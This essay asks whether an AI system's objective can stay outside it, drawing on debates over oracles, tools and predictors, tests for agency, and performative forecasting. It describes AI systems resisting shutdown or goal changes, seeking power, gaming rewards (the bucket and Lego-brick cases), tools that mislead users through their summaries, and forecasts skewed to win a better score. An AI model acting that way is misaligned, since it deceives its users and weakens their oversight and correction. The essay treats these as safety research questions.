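# Can an AI system's objective be kept outside it? Oracles, tools, predictors and how goals return

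## What does it mean to keep a system's objective outside it?

Some proposals for safe general-purpose AI avoid giving the system a goal of its own. The system only answers questions, makes predictions or searches through options. The objective, meaning the standard for judging which outcomes or outputs are better, stays with the users, overseers or separate code around the system.

One proposal is an oracle, a system whose only outputs are answers to questions. Another is a tool AI, which computes and displays options while people decide and act. The discussion forum LessWrong credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose example was Google Maps, which plots a route but doesn't drive the car. A third is a predictor, which gives probabilities for statements or for the continuation of a text. All three differ from an agent, a system that chooses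 its outputs because of the effects they will have. Developers are building more agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents as systems that act in the world with limited human oversight, and concludes that they became markedly more capable over the preceding year.

Someone who wrote a chess program in the 1980s could point to the lines of code that held its objective. Nobody can do that with a system that learned its behaviour from data, so an explanation of "outside" has to start with how training works.

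### Training objectives and learned goals

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two main ways.

In training by prediction, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every word that might come next. A training program compares this with the word that did come next and nudges the weights to make that word more probable. Over a whole body of text, the program is trying to maximise

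$$\sum_t \log p_w(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the word at position $t$ and $w$ stands for the weights. Nothing in the formula refers to what happens after someone reads the prediction.

In reinforcement learning, the network produces actions, which may be chess moves, computer commands or whole answers, and a person or a program scores the results with a number called the reward. Training then makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of

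$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, so this kind of training does favour actions for what they bring about. Most chatbots go through both. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a long paper that proposes a non-agentic design called Scientist AI, names text prediction and the production of answers that human raters like as the main forces behind learning in current general-purpose systems.

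Each formula is a training objective, the quantity that training adjusts the system to improve. A learned goal is an outcome that the trained system's behaviour reliably steers toward, whether or not anyone specified it. After training, the system keeps the weights but not the formula, and the weights may steer toward something that was only correlated with high scores. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), which is largely sceptical of AI catastrophe arguments, describes some small examples. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it also learned the goal of collecting keys. In environments full of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees as fast as it could where they were plentiful, then deforested new environments.

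The training objective itself can also differ from what the designers wanted. One system in Thorstad's collection earned reward for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the top of the red brick when the system released it, so it stood the red brick on end and let it fall.

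"The system's objective" can therefore mean what people wanted, the formula they wrote down, or whatever the trained system steers toward, which is its learned goal. A proposal to keep the objective outside the system is mainly a proposal that the system should have no learned goal.

### Where an objective can sit

Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI system how to cut waiting times. The preference for short waits has to be somewhere, or the answer would be no use to her. It could be in any of five places.

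The objective could be in the training signal. A developer might train the system by reinforcement learning in a simulated hospital, rewarding it for each minute cut from the average recorded wait. Recorded waits fall when staff treat patients faster, but also when reception registers patients later or the hospital sends its slow cases elsewhere. The reward is the same in each case. If the developer instead trained the system only to predict what happened in hospitals in the past, the training signal would not favor short waits.

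Training with rewards may leave a preference for low recorded waits in the system's weights. That preference would then bias everything the system produced, including its answers to a question about surgical infections. It would be hard to find by inspection, since even current networks are difficult to interpret. Oracles, tools and predictors are supposed to have no such preference in their weights.

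The objective could also be in the query. The manager types "How could we cut waiting times?", and without that sentence nothing in the exchange would favour short waits. Even a model trained only to predict text can serve a goal this way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how the input text states the goal and the model produces a sample of what a person with that goal would presumably have written. An instruction is outside the system in the sense that anyone can read it and delete it, but it shapes every word of the output while the model is working from it.

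A scaffold is ordinary code that repeatedly calls a model, stores the results and may carry out actions. The hospital's programmer could write a loop that prompts the model for the next step toward shorter waits, carries out that step in the booking system, feeds back the new figures and repeats until the average wait drops below two hours. The target and the stopping rule are in the loop, while the model answers one question at a time. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes present-day language models as not particularly agentic on their own, but says they behave agentically within a larger system of this sort, where software automatically carries out the model's plan and updates it based on feedback.

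The objective could instead stay in the manager's head. She asks the system what the median wait would be in March if the hospital opened a second triage desk, then asks the same about longer evening clinics. The system gives her a probability distribution for each option but doesn't rank them. She weighs the predicted waits against cost, staff exhaustion and the risk of rushed diagnoses.

A system can have objectives in several of these places at once, and a commercial product may have them in four. Designs differ in which places they deliberately leave without an objective, and in how anyone would know that those places stayed empty.

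### Why anyone wants it outside

People are bad at writing down what they want. The general form of this problem is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target. The usual example, probably apocryphal, is a nail factory that met a quota for the number of nails by making huge quantities of tiny, useless ones and, when the quota changed to weight, made a few enormous, useless ones. Similarly, suppose a manager wants patients to be seen soon and treated well, but the target is the recorded average wait. Reducing the recorded wait improves care at first, but past some point further reductions make care worse. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concludes that a more capable optimiser gets past that point more often.

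Thorstad thinks this worry belongs to an older picture in which programmers hard-code a crude goal. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows that a language model can interpret a badly worded goal sensibly, but it is weaker evidence of how a model's weights would change over months of being rewarded for raising a badly chosen number. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out a further problem with taking good answers as evidence, which is that a system with misaligned internal objectives may still look helpful because helpful behaviour is useful to it.

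The other reason for leaving goals out is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted", even when their goals were harmless. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot would have a motive to break into computers for computing power and to rob banks for money to buy chess books and tutors. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its standard form. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, since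 a later version with another goal would not pursue the present one. Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself correct a bad goal.

A hospital AI system with a lasting goal of short waits would have reasons of this kind to seek a bigger budget and to resist a manager who decided that preventing infections mattered more. The main attraction of keeping the objective outside the system is that a system with no lasting goal has no such reasons.

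Tarsney makes the thesis precise by considering an agent that maximises expected utility and whose utility function is drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no assignment of utilities ruled out. A means is convergent if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. Suppose one door leads to outcome *a* and another to a free choice between *b* and *c*. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the second door is better with probability 2/3, which illustrates why keeping options open tends to be convergent. Tarsney finds that power, suitably defined, is convergent too. He also proves that no ranking by power covers all the options an agent might face, so in many situations the thesis yields no prediction. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts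 from random desires, and finds some bias toward leaving less to chance and toward preserving one's desires.

Thorstad objects that power may well serve an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe has to show that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show that. He seems right about how much is missing. But the case for keeping objectives outside a system needs only two weaker claims, that a lasting goal gives a capable system some reason to resist correction and that nobody can yet check reliably whether its other values outweigh that reason.

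### Telling whether a system has a goal

Anyone who claims that a design has no goal inside it needs a way to test for one. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a causal test, under which a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

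Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. This adaptation marks the mouse's move as a decision. To test whether the mouse's position is an objective or only a means to one, the experimenter cuts the link between its position and the cheese. The mouse then stops responding to changes in how the ice affects its position, so position was only a means.

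Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it as before, so the thermostat alone fails the test for agency. Its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems produced by reinforcement learning, where the frozen network generally fails the test but the network together with its training passes.

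The test can also reveal influence that designers believed they had removed. An earlier paper led by Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, proposed scoring a content recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than real clicks, so that the recommender would gain nothing by shifting people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues noticed that engineers commonly fit such user models to past click data. If people began to react differently to what they saw, the click data would change, which would change the predicted clicks and, in turn, the recommender's policy. On that reading, the recommender is still adapting to how it influences people.

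In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) at LawZero, which is developing the Scientist AI design, judge a system's agency by three pillars, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. They argue that removing any one pillar substantially reduces the danger. They want to keep the intelligence, limit the affordances and prevent goal-directedness. To prevent goal-directedness, they rely on a property of training called consequence invariance, which means that training never favours a predictor because of the effects of its answers.

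Suppose a weather model is fitted to decades of archived measurements, and cloud-seeding crews then start to fly whenever it forecasts a drought, so that its forecasts now change the rain. The deployed model still computes the same function and fails the causal test. Retraining it on the old archive would not change that result, because forecasts did not affect the rain recorded there, but retraining it on records from after the seeding began could. On the three pillars, the model scores low for affordances and, if its training rewards only accuracy, low for goal-directedness too.

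However, Kenton and colleagues also analyse a "critic", a component that predicts reward and learns by minimising squared error, and their method classifies it as an agent whose objective is to keep that error small. By the same reasoning, the weather model plus its training process is an agent that pursues good scores. This is less alarming than it sounds as long as the forecast can affect the score only through its accuracy, and not by changing the weather. A forecaster trained with a heavier penalty for missed storms is an awkward case for the LawZero account. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a classifier trained on plain likelihood has no preference, but that one trained with double weight on one class does. The forecaster would presumably have a preference too, though about errors and not about storms.

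Both approaches give a clear yes for a chess engine, with one qualification. If someone edits the rules so that a knight moves like a bishop, an engine that searches through future positions immediately chooses different moves. But a neural network that picks its moves without search would play as before until someone retrained it. In either case, the training or the search favours winning over losing, which is goal-directedness in LawZero's sense. Limits on the other two pillars keep the engine harmless, since it can only move pieces and knows only chess. The bank-robbing chess robot has the same goal without those limits.

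The chatbot is harder to classify. If it changes its advice when the manager describes a different hospital, that is little evidence of a goal, since any question-answerer responds to the facts in the question. A better test would keep the hospital the same and tell the chatbot that this manager always does the reverse of what it recommends. A system that only answers would still name the measures that shorten waits, while one that chose its words for their effect on waits would recommend the opposite. A chatbot could plausibly do either, depending on its fine-tuning and on how the manager phrased the request. Under LawZero's pillars, the classification is also a matter of degree. A model of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human ratings typically add some goal-directedness, and its affordances are whatever its operator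 connects it to. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tried to measure how readily models used their abilities toward a goal they were given, and found that most models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI fell short of full goal-directedness. It tested models from early 2025 on goals supplied by the task, so its result is little evidence about goals in the weights.

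Some researchers doubt that any such measurement is possible. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness is not an objective quantity and that any verdict is only a measure of how well a formal model fits the system. Kenton and colleagues concede that whether a variable counts as a decision or an objective depends on which other variables the analyst includes. The causal test is still useful, because once people agree on a boundary they can run the interventions and compare results. At the hospital, an analyst may find no agent in the language model alone, but will find something that steers toward short waits if the boundary also includes the loop and the booking system.

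## Is a system that only advises safer than one that acts?

In 2012 Karnofsky published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research charity that worked on making superintelligent AI safe. The institute hoped to build a "Friendly AI" itself, an agent with a utility function (a formula that scores every outcome) chosen so well that people could let the agent act freely. Karnofsky's second objection, which a LessWrong member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had barely considered building a system that doesn't act.

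### Karnofsky's tool

Karnofsky defines an agent as a program that uses an existing data set $D$ to calculate which action $A$ would maximise some parameter $P$, and then executes $A$. A tool does the same calculation and could be identical up to the last step, where it summarises the result for the user instead of executing $A$. The summary covers what $A$ is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions score well.

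In Karnofsky's Google Maps example, the software scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic. A driver who dislikes the top-scoring route can change a setting and get another. Nothing in the software depends on whether she takes the route, so it has no incentive to mislead her. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked this way or could easily be made to. Even Watson, the program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its candidate answers with a score beside each.

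He had worked out the design a year earlier, in a phone call and a string of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to create Skype. In the published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discuss a "Google Maps AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability or better across intellectual tasks), and Karnofsky sketches its code. One function turns the user's request $q$ into a utility function $U_q$. Another, $f$, predicts the outcome of an action from fixed data. The program runs through all possible actions and reports the one whose predicted outcome scores highest:

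$$A^* = \arg\max_{A} \, U_q\big(f(A, D)\big).$$

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function $f$ needed abilities beyond those of existing people and computers. He pictured it as predicting the way humans do, but on better hardware. He couldn't see what in such a program would lead it to seize other computers or rewrite itself.

He also insisted that a tool was different from an oracle. He took discussions of oracles to be about either a hostile agent locked in a box or an agent whose utility function made it "wish" to answer helpfully, and he thought a utility function for helpfulness would be about as hard to write as a Friendly one. His tool uses $U_q$ only to sort options for one request and has no instruction to make the score high in the real world. It still counts as an oracle in the broader sense of the word, but one without a goal.

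Karnofsky's critique also answers some replies he had already heard. One was that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, which would inevitably produce an agent. He answered that a tool could take part in a self-improvement process that stopped after a set number of rounds and produced a better tool. Others said that a tool would have to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He would hold $D$ fixed and let the tool recommend what to collect, and people would stop reviewing particular steps only once those steps had proved reliable. Others expected somebody to build an agent anyway, to win a race for power. He replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to use the institute's safety theory.

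### Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky quotes an older essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute. Yudkowsky argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because very few possible answers are good. Karnofsky rightly found this vague. A rule for which branch of a search to explore next is a goal of a sort, but it concerns the search. A route planner has such a rule without aiming to change the roads.

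Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky was more specific. It argued, among other things, that no machine can run through "all possible actions". A plan with twenty steps and ten options at each step has $10^{20}$ versions, and a computer scoring a billion of them a second would need more than 3,000 years to finish. A real plan for curing a disease has far more possible versions. The program would need heuristics to find promising plans, and most of its intelligence would lie in those heuristics. It could still display a plan without executing it, just as a chess program can display a move without playing it, even though it also skips most possible lines of play. But Karnofsky's few lines of code leave out the part that would be hardest to build and inspect.

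Someone also has to choose $P$. A driver usually wants to arrive soon, and travel time measures that well enough, but no single number captures what the hospital manager wants. Yudkowsky thought that even a halfway decent approximation of a user's wishes was an unsolved problem, whereas Karnofsky had treated $U_q$ as ordinary human-level understanding of what a speaker means. Even if Yudkowsky is right, the tool has a clear advantage here. If $P$ is badly chosen, the tool gives the manager a bad suggestion, which she can reject before asking again, whereas an agent would already have started acting on it.

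However, that advantage depends on the user's ability to recognise a bad suggestion, and Yudkowsky thought that the reasoning behind a powerful system's plan might be far beyond the user's understanding. In the discussion that followed, he gave the example of the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar programming contest, which blended 107 algorithms. He thought it would be much harder to work out why it produced a given result than to follow a route on a map. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good interfaces for that purpose, but said he hadn't checked.

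To make the discussion more precise, Karnofsky suggested asking what a tool version of AIXI would look like. AIXI is a mathematical design for an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI makes predictions by combining a huge set of programs, each of which predicts the next bit of sensory input. One program might represent the world as atoms and another as something no person would recognise, so he thought the designers would have no way to find "what happens to the patients" inside AIXI and display it. Karnofsky accepted that this sounded hard in the abstract but said that normal software had repeatedly coped with similar problems. Yudkowsky's view has held up better on this point, because neural networks are much closer to AIXI than to Google Maps in how hard they are to interpret.

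A program that writes a "user-friendly" summary of a plan has to pick one summary out of many, so it needs a standard for picking. Yudkowsky pointed out that if the standard is how good the final outcome is, the program might tell the user something false because believing it would lead her to do what the program scores as best. If the standard is how happy she ends up, the program has an incentive to persuade her to take drugs. The accuracy of her understanding would be a better standard, but somebody would have to define it.

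Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents* (2012), took this further and concluded that the criteria for a good summary take the place of the Friendly utility function. Suppose a summary counts as good if people in the future agree that it was. Then a plan to kill everyone might rank first under the label "cure all humans", and so might a plan to rewire people's minds until they agreed. The designers couldn't use the tool to choose better criteria, because they would be comparing summaries of plans they didn't understand. They could train it on toy problems and spot-check the results. Armstrong thought this was better than nothing but not much of a safeguard.

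### Scoring the plan or scoring the advice

Much of the disagreement depends on what the program scores. In Karnofsky's formula, $f(A, D)$ is the predicted outcome if someone carries out $A$. Armstrong's most alarming examples require a program that scores the outcome of *showing* $A$ to someone. These two scores can differ even in a small case.

Suppose the manager's system is considering two plans. Closing the walk-in clinic would cut the average wait by 60 minutes, but there is only a 10% chance the staff would agree. Adding a second triage desk would cut it by 20 minutes, with a 90% chance of agreement. If the system scores each plan as though someone had carried it out, the closure scores higher, at 60 minutes to 20. If it scores the expected effect of displaying each plan, the triage desk scores higher, with an expected cut of $0.9 \times 20 = 18$ minutes against $0.1 \times 60 = 6$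 for the closure.

The second way of scoring can reward misleading advice if the system also chooses its words, although it looks more sensible when the wording is fixed. Suppose the system could falsely describe the closure as a short trial, and that this would raise the chance of agreement to 80%. The misleading version then scores $0.8 \times 60 = 48$, more than any other option, whereas the false description gains nothing under Karnofsky's scoring.

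Most of Armstrong's warnings about seduction apply to the version that scores displays. He imagined a plan that began by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could keep killing, but people following a tool's advice would become suspicious and stop, so the plan would be inefficient. He inferred that a tool would propose only plans that people couldn't stop or would never want to stop. That follows if the tool counts people's reactions in the score. If it doesn't, the murderous plan may still score highest, and the user will see it and be horrified.

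So Karnofsky's proposal withstands this objection, at least in theory, if the scoring ignores how people will respond and a fixed routine does the summarising. Both conditions make the system less useful. A fixed routine is enough for a map but probably not for a thousand-page plan to reorganise a health service. And a system that ignores people's reactions will keep recommending plans that nobody will carry out. Eventually the manager will ask for a plan her colleagues would accept, which puts their reactions back into the score.

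### What Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed on

Neither man thought the Google Maps AGI would be harmless. Karnofsky wrote that it would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and he worried more about someone using it to take over the world than about the machine's own behaviour. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people impose checks and balances. In 2012 he claimed that a general system in tool mode would be "far more safe" than the same system in agent mode.

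Tallinn's main reply was that the arrangement was unstable, because anyone could wrap the predictor in a trivial "master" program that acted on its answers. His example was a program that repeatedly queried the predictor about which data packets to send over the internet in order to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that turning his tool into an agent this way would probably be easy, but he wasn't sure that an agent that could only send packets would achieve as much as a well-funded person.

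Tallinn also asked what an oracle would do with a very hard question, such as whether a given program ever halts, and what would stop it from acquiring more computing power to find out. Karnofsky's position seems stronger here. A calculation on fixed hardware that runs out of time fails to finish. To acquire more machines, the program would need some way to affect them and something inside it that favoured doing so, and Karnofsky's sketch includes neither. Tallinn replied that $f$ itself worried him. He thought Karnofsky had hidden all the potential problems inside a predictor good enough to count as general intelligence. He put the chance that the first AGI would be of this kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to build a different kind below 10% and probably below 1%. Multiplying several uncertain conditions together does give a small number, but this is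 an estimate of what people will build and do, and it leaves open whether a tool would be safer to build.

Karnofsky's best argument may be that if designers can write an AGI's utility function by hand, they should also be able to replace its instruction to execute with an instruction to display. It is hard to think of a path to AGI that would allow the first but not the second. He admitted that some paths, such as a black-box copy of a human brain, might rule out tool mode, but said that most of them would rule out the institute's Friendliness theory too. Neural networks turned out to be largely such a path, since no line of code separates scoring the options from presenting them. The argument therefore still counts against the institute's original programme, but developers haven't built the tool he described, with scores that people can inspect. The part of his proposal that still applies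 is that developers can refuse to connect a network to anything that acts.

Yudkowsky accepted a reader's summary of his position, according to which the institute could be valuable even if tool AI turned out to be the right approach, because making a tool safe would take much the same skills as making an agent safe. This is compatible with Karnofsky's claim that the tool is safer. The two disagreed about how much of the safety problem remains when a program reports its results instead of acting on them.

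### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Oracles had their own literature by then. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways of controlling an oracle in *Thinking inside the box* and found that even this narrow approach presented considerable challenges. Karnofsky complained that they assumed an oracle was an agent in a box. Armstrong thought a tool was only slightly safer than a free agent and preferred to work on oracles. Designers who acknowledge that they are building an oracle at least know that it has a motivation they have to get right.

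Bostrom sorted AI systems by how much they do between one human decision and the next. The hospital manager asks an oracle how to shorten waits and then decides what to do. She tells a genie to get the average wait under two hours, and it does so and then waits for her next command. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate, perhaps to run the hospital well, and needs no further commands. Tallinn passed this scheme on to Karnofsky in 2011, while Bostrom was still writing the book that became *Superintelligence* (2014).

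Tallinn suspected that the boundaries between these kinds of system were thin. He argued that if a tool contained a predictor good enough to count as an oracle, adding a main loop would make it a genie or a sovereign. That may be fair as a description of the software, but the manager's position is quite different in each case. With an oracle, she can notice a problem after every answer. With a genie, she may notice only after it has finished, and with a sovereign, she may never be asked.

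The published book added a fourth type, tools, which are software not designed to pursue goals. Bostrom doubted that leaving out the goal would be enough, because a sufficiently powerful search may find a solution that meets the stated criterion in a way its user never intended. The robot that stood a Lego brick on end met its reward criterion in this way. If a manager asked for the staffing plan with the lowest recorded waits, a weak search would shuffle the rota, but a stronger one might find a plan under which the sickest patients never reach reception, so their waits are never recorded. It could find this plan just by scoring the options, without wanting the result. The manager would probably catch this example, but she might not catch one that took a year to show its effects. Whether a plan can be dangerous regardless of who carries it out is a separate question.

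### Byrnes's case for stopping at oracles

The writer Gwern Branwen argues from competition that even if safe oracles are possible, people may build agents because agents do more. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, argued that this is backwards. He explicitly assumed oracles that gave honest, non-manipulative answers and had no motive to escape, and said he wasn't claiming they would be easy to make.

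His main argument was that someone will always be tempted to try a more powerful and less safe design. A restrained agent achieves less than an unrestrained one, so making agents safe doesn't remove the need for people to agree on a stopping point. Oracles seemed to him a good place to stop because they could already deliver much of the benefit by helping people invent things and think through decisions. If an oracle proved too weak, people could ask it how to build a better one and make the changes themselves, or ask it how to design a safe agent.

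Byrnes also thought the agreement would be easier to enforce at that point. A rogue employee with access to a well-behaved agent might only need to delete the code that makes it ask permission. Turning an oracle into an agent would probably take more work, although Byrnes admitted that he couldn't say how much, or whether there would be a barrier at all. The rule would also be simple to check: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." An outside auditor has some chance of verifying that, whereas nobody knows how to verify that an agent's impact on the world is low enough.

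This last argument is the strongest part of the essay, since it doesn't depend on a theory of what goes on inside the system. In the comments, one reader asked about a voice assistant that could phone a hospital on request, and Byrnes said it would definitely be an agent. That answer keeps the line clear, but it also means an ordinary product would cross it early. Another commenter objected that a company would insist its latest upgrade was still narrow AI and so exempt from the rule, and that no clear boundary separates narrow from general systems. Byrnes granted that if agreement was impossible at any stage, it didn't matter which stage was easier. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post was old, had some errors and was "certainly not reflective of my current thinking". He didn't specify which arguments he had given up. By then his arguments also faced a practical difficulty, because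 developers were not treating the screen as a boundary. The agents they have built since then send messages and run code.

### The view that AI is always a tool

Some writers deny that any current AI system is an agent, so for them the question hardly arises. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said in a television interview that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention, and must monitor and reflect on its own conduct, which machines can't currently do. She defends describing AI as a tool rather than as a competitor or a collaborator. In her view, calling AI a collaborator treats people and machines as equals when only people can bear responsibility.

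Margaryan's definition requires much more than Karnofsky's, under which an agent only has to calculate an action and execute it. A program can do that without reflecting on anything. By her standard, Tallinn's loop, which sends packets to strip the oxygen from the air, would be a tool, and a person would be answerable for having switched it on. Her view helps decide whom to blame, but it doesn't reduce the danger from the loop, and she doesn't claim that calling something a tool makes it safe. She warns that people may come to depend on these tools and the logic built into them, which could diminish their own autonomy. Her warning applies to the hospital manager too. If the manager approves every recommendation because the last fifty worked, she still formally decides, but the system's advice takes effect almost as directly as an agent's actions would.

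## Does a system scored on accuracy gain from changing what it predicts?

People act on a predictor's forecasts even though it gives no advice. If the hospital manager reads that the emergency department has a 90% chance of being overwhelmed on Saturday, she calls in more staff and the chance falls. Whether a system trained for accuracy would learn to exploit such effects depends on how its developers score it and how they use the score in training.

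### Forecasts that change nothing

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Under squared-error loss, a forecaster who gives an event probability $q$ loses $(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $q^2$ if it doesn't. If the true chance is $p$, the expected loss is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The term $(q-p)^2$ is the penalty for being wrong, and it is zero when the forecast equals the true chance. The term $p(1-p)$ is what even a perfect forecaster loses because the event is uncertain. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and zero for a certainty. A forecaster who can't affect $p$ can't reduce the second term, and so does best by reporting $p$. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 70% expects to lose 0.21 by forecasting 70%, 0.25 by forecasting 50% and 0.30 by forecasting 100%.

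A scoring rule is proper if an honest report always gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Squared error and the logarithmic rule are both strictly proper. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. Language models learn to predict text under this rule, so this part of their training rewards honest probabilities about the next word.

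All of this assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) says that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and credits McCarthy with writing it down in 1956.

### Forecasts that change the event

A prediction is performative if publishing it changes the chance of what it predicts. The true chance $p$ is then a function of the forecast $q$, written $p = f(q)$. A fixed point is a forecast that is correct once people have reacted to it, so that $f(q) = q$.

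Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a run on a bank. If the forecast is 10%, most depositors leave their money in the bank and the chance of a run is 10%. If it is 98%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 98%. Both forecasts are honest, and both are fixed points, meaning that each is correct once published. But under squared-error scoring, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for the 98% forecast, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. A system that chose the forecast with the lower expected loss would predict 98% and so make a run much more likely.

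Johannes Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and their co-authors proved a general version of this in a forum post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*. If a strictly proper rule treats the two outcomes alike, the fixed point nearer to 0% or 100% always scores better. They also showed that a rule that treats them differently can favour whichever outcome its designer prefers. One such rule scores by squared error and adds a one-point bonus whenever there is no run. It is still strictly proper, because a forecaster without influence can't affect how often the bonus comes. A forecaster with influence would now do much better by publishing 10%. That would be good for depositors, but somebody has to decide that bank runs are bad and write that judgment into the score, which using a predictor was supposed to make unnecessary.

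The trouble doesn't depend on having several fixed points. Suppose that forecasts of a petrol shortage make some drivers fill their tanks early, so that the chance of a shortage is $0.2 + 0.4q$ when the forecast is $q$. The only honest forecast is one third, because $0.2 + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}$, and its expected loss is $\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.222$. For any other forecast, the expected loss is

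$$(0.2+0.4q)(1-q)^2 + (0.8-0.4q)\,q^2 = 0.2 + 0.2q^2,$$

which is smallest when $q = 0$. So the best-scoring forecast is that a shortage is impossible, even though the true chance is then 20%. Moving from one third to zero adds a penalty of 0.04 for inaccuracy, but it also makes shortages rarer, which cuts the unavoidable part of the loss from 0.222 to 0.16.

The logarithmic rule is less extreme here because it gives an infinite loss to anyone who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen. The best-scoring forecast under that rule is about 18%, still nine points below the true chance of about 27%.

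Treutlein, Hudson and their co-authors compare the forecaster to a trader who has bought many contracts that pay a dollar if a certain candidate wins. If buying a few more at an inflated price would improve the candidate's chances, the expected gain on the contracts the trader already holds could outweigh the small loss on the new ones. The market price would then no longer match what the trader believes.

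### How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, assumed a forecaster who knows how people will react and picks the forecast with the highest expected score. For any strictly proper rule, and any fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%, they constructed a reaction under which that is the only fixed point and some other forecast scores better. They also showed that if the reaction is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, then with probability one no forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is both honest and optimal. The proof needs a smooth scoring rule and a random draw that doesn't favour any exact value. Under those conditions, honesty would be optimal only if two slopes cancelled exactly, which almost never happens.

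Their bank-run example has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under squared error, the 10% and 90% forecasts each have an expected loss of 0.09. But a forecaster could beat both by declaring a run certain, which would make the true chance of a run 94.6% and the expected loss 0.054.

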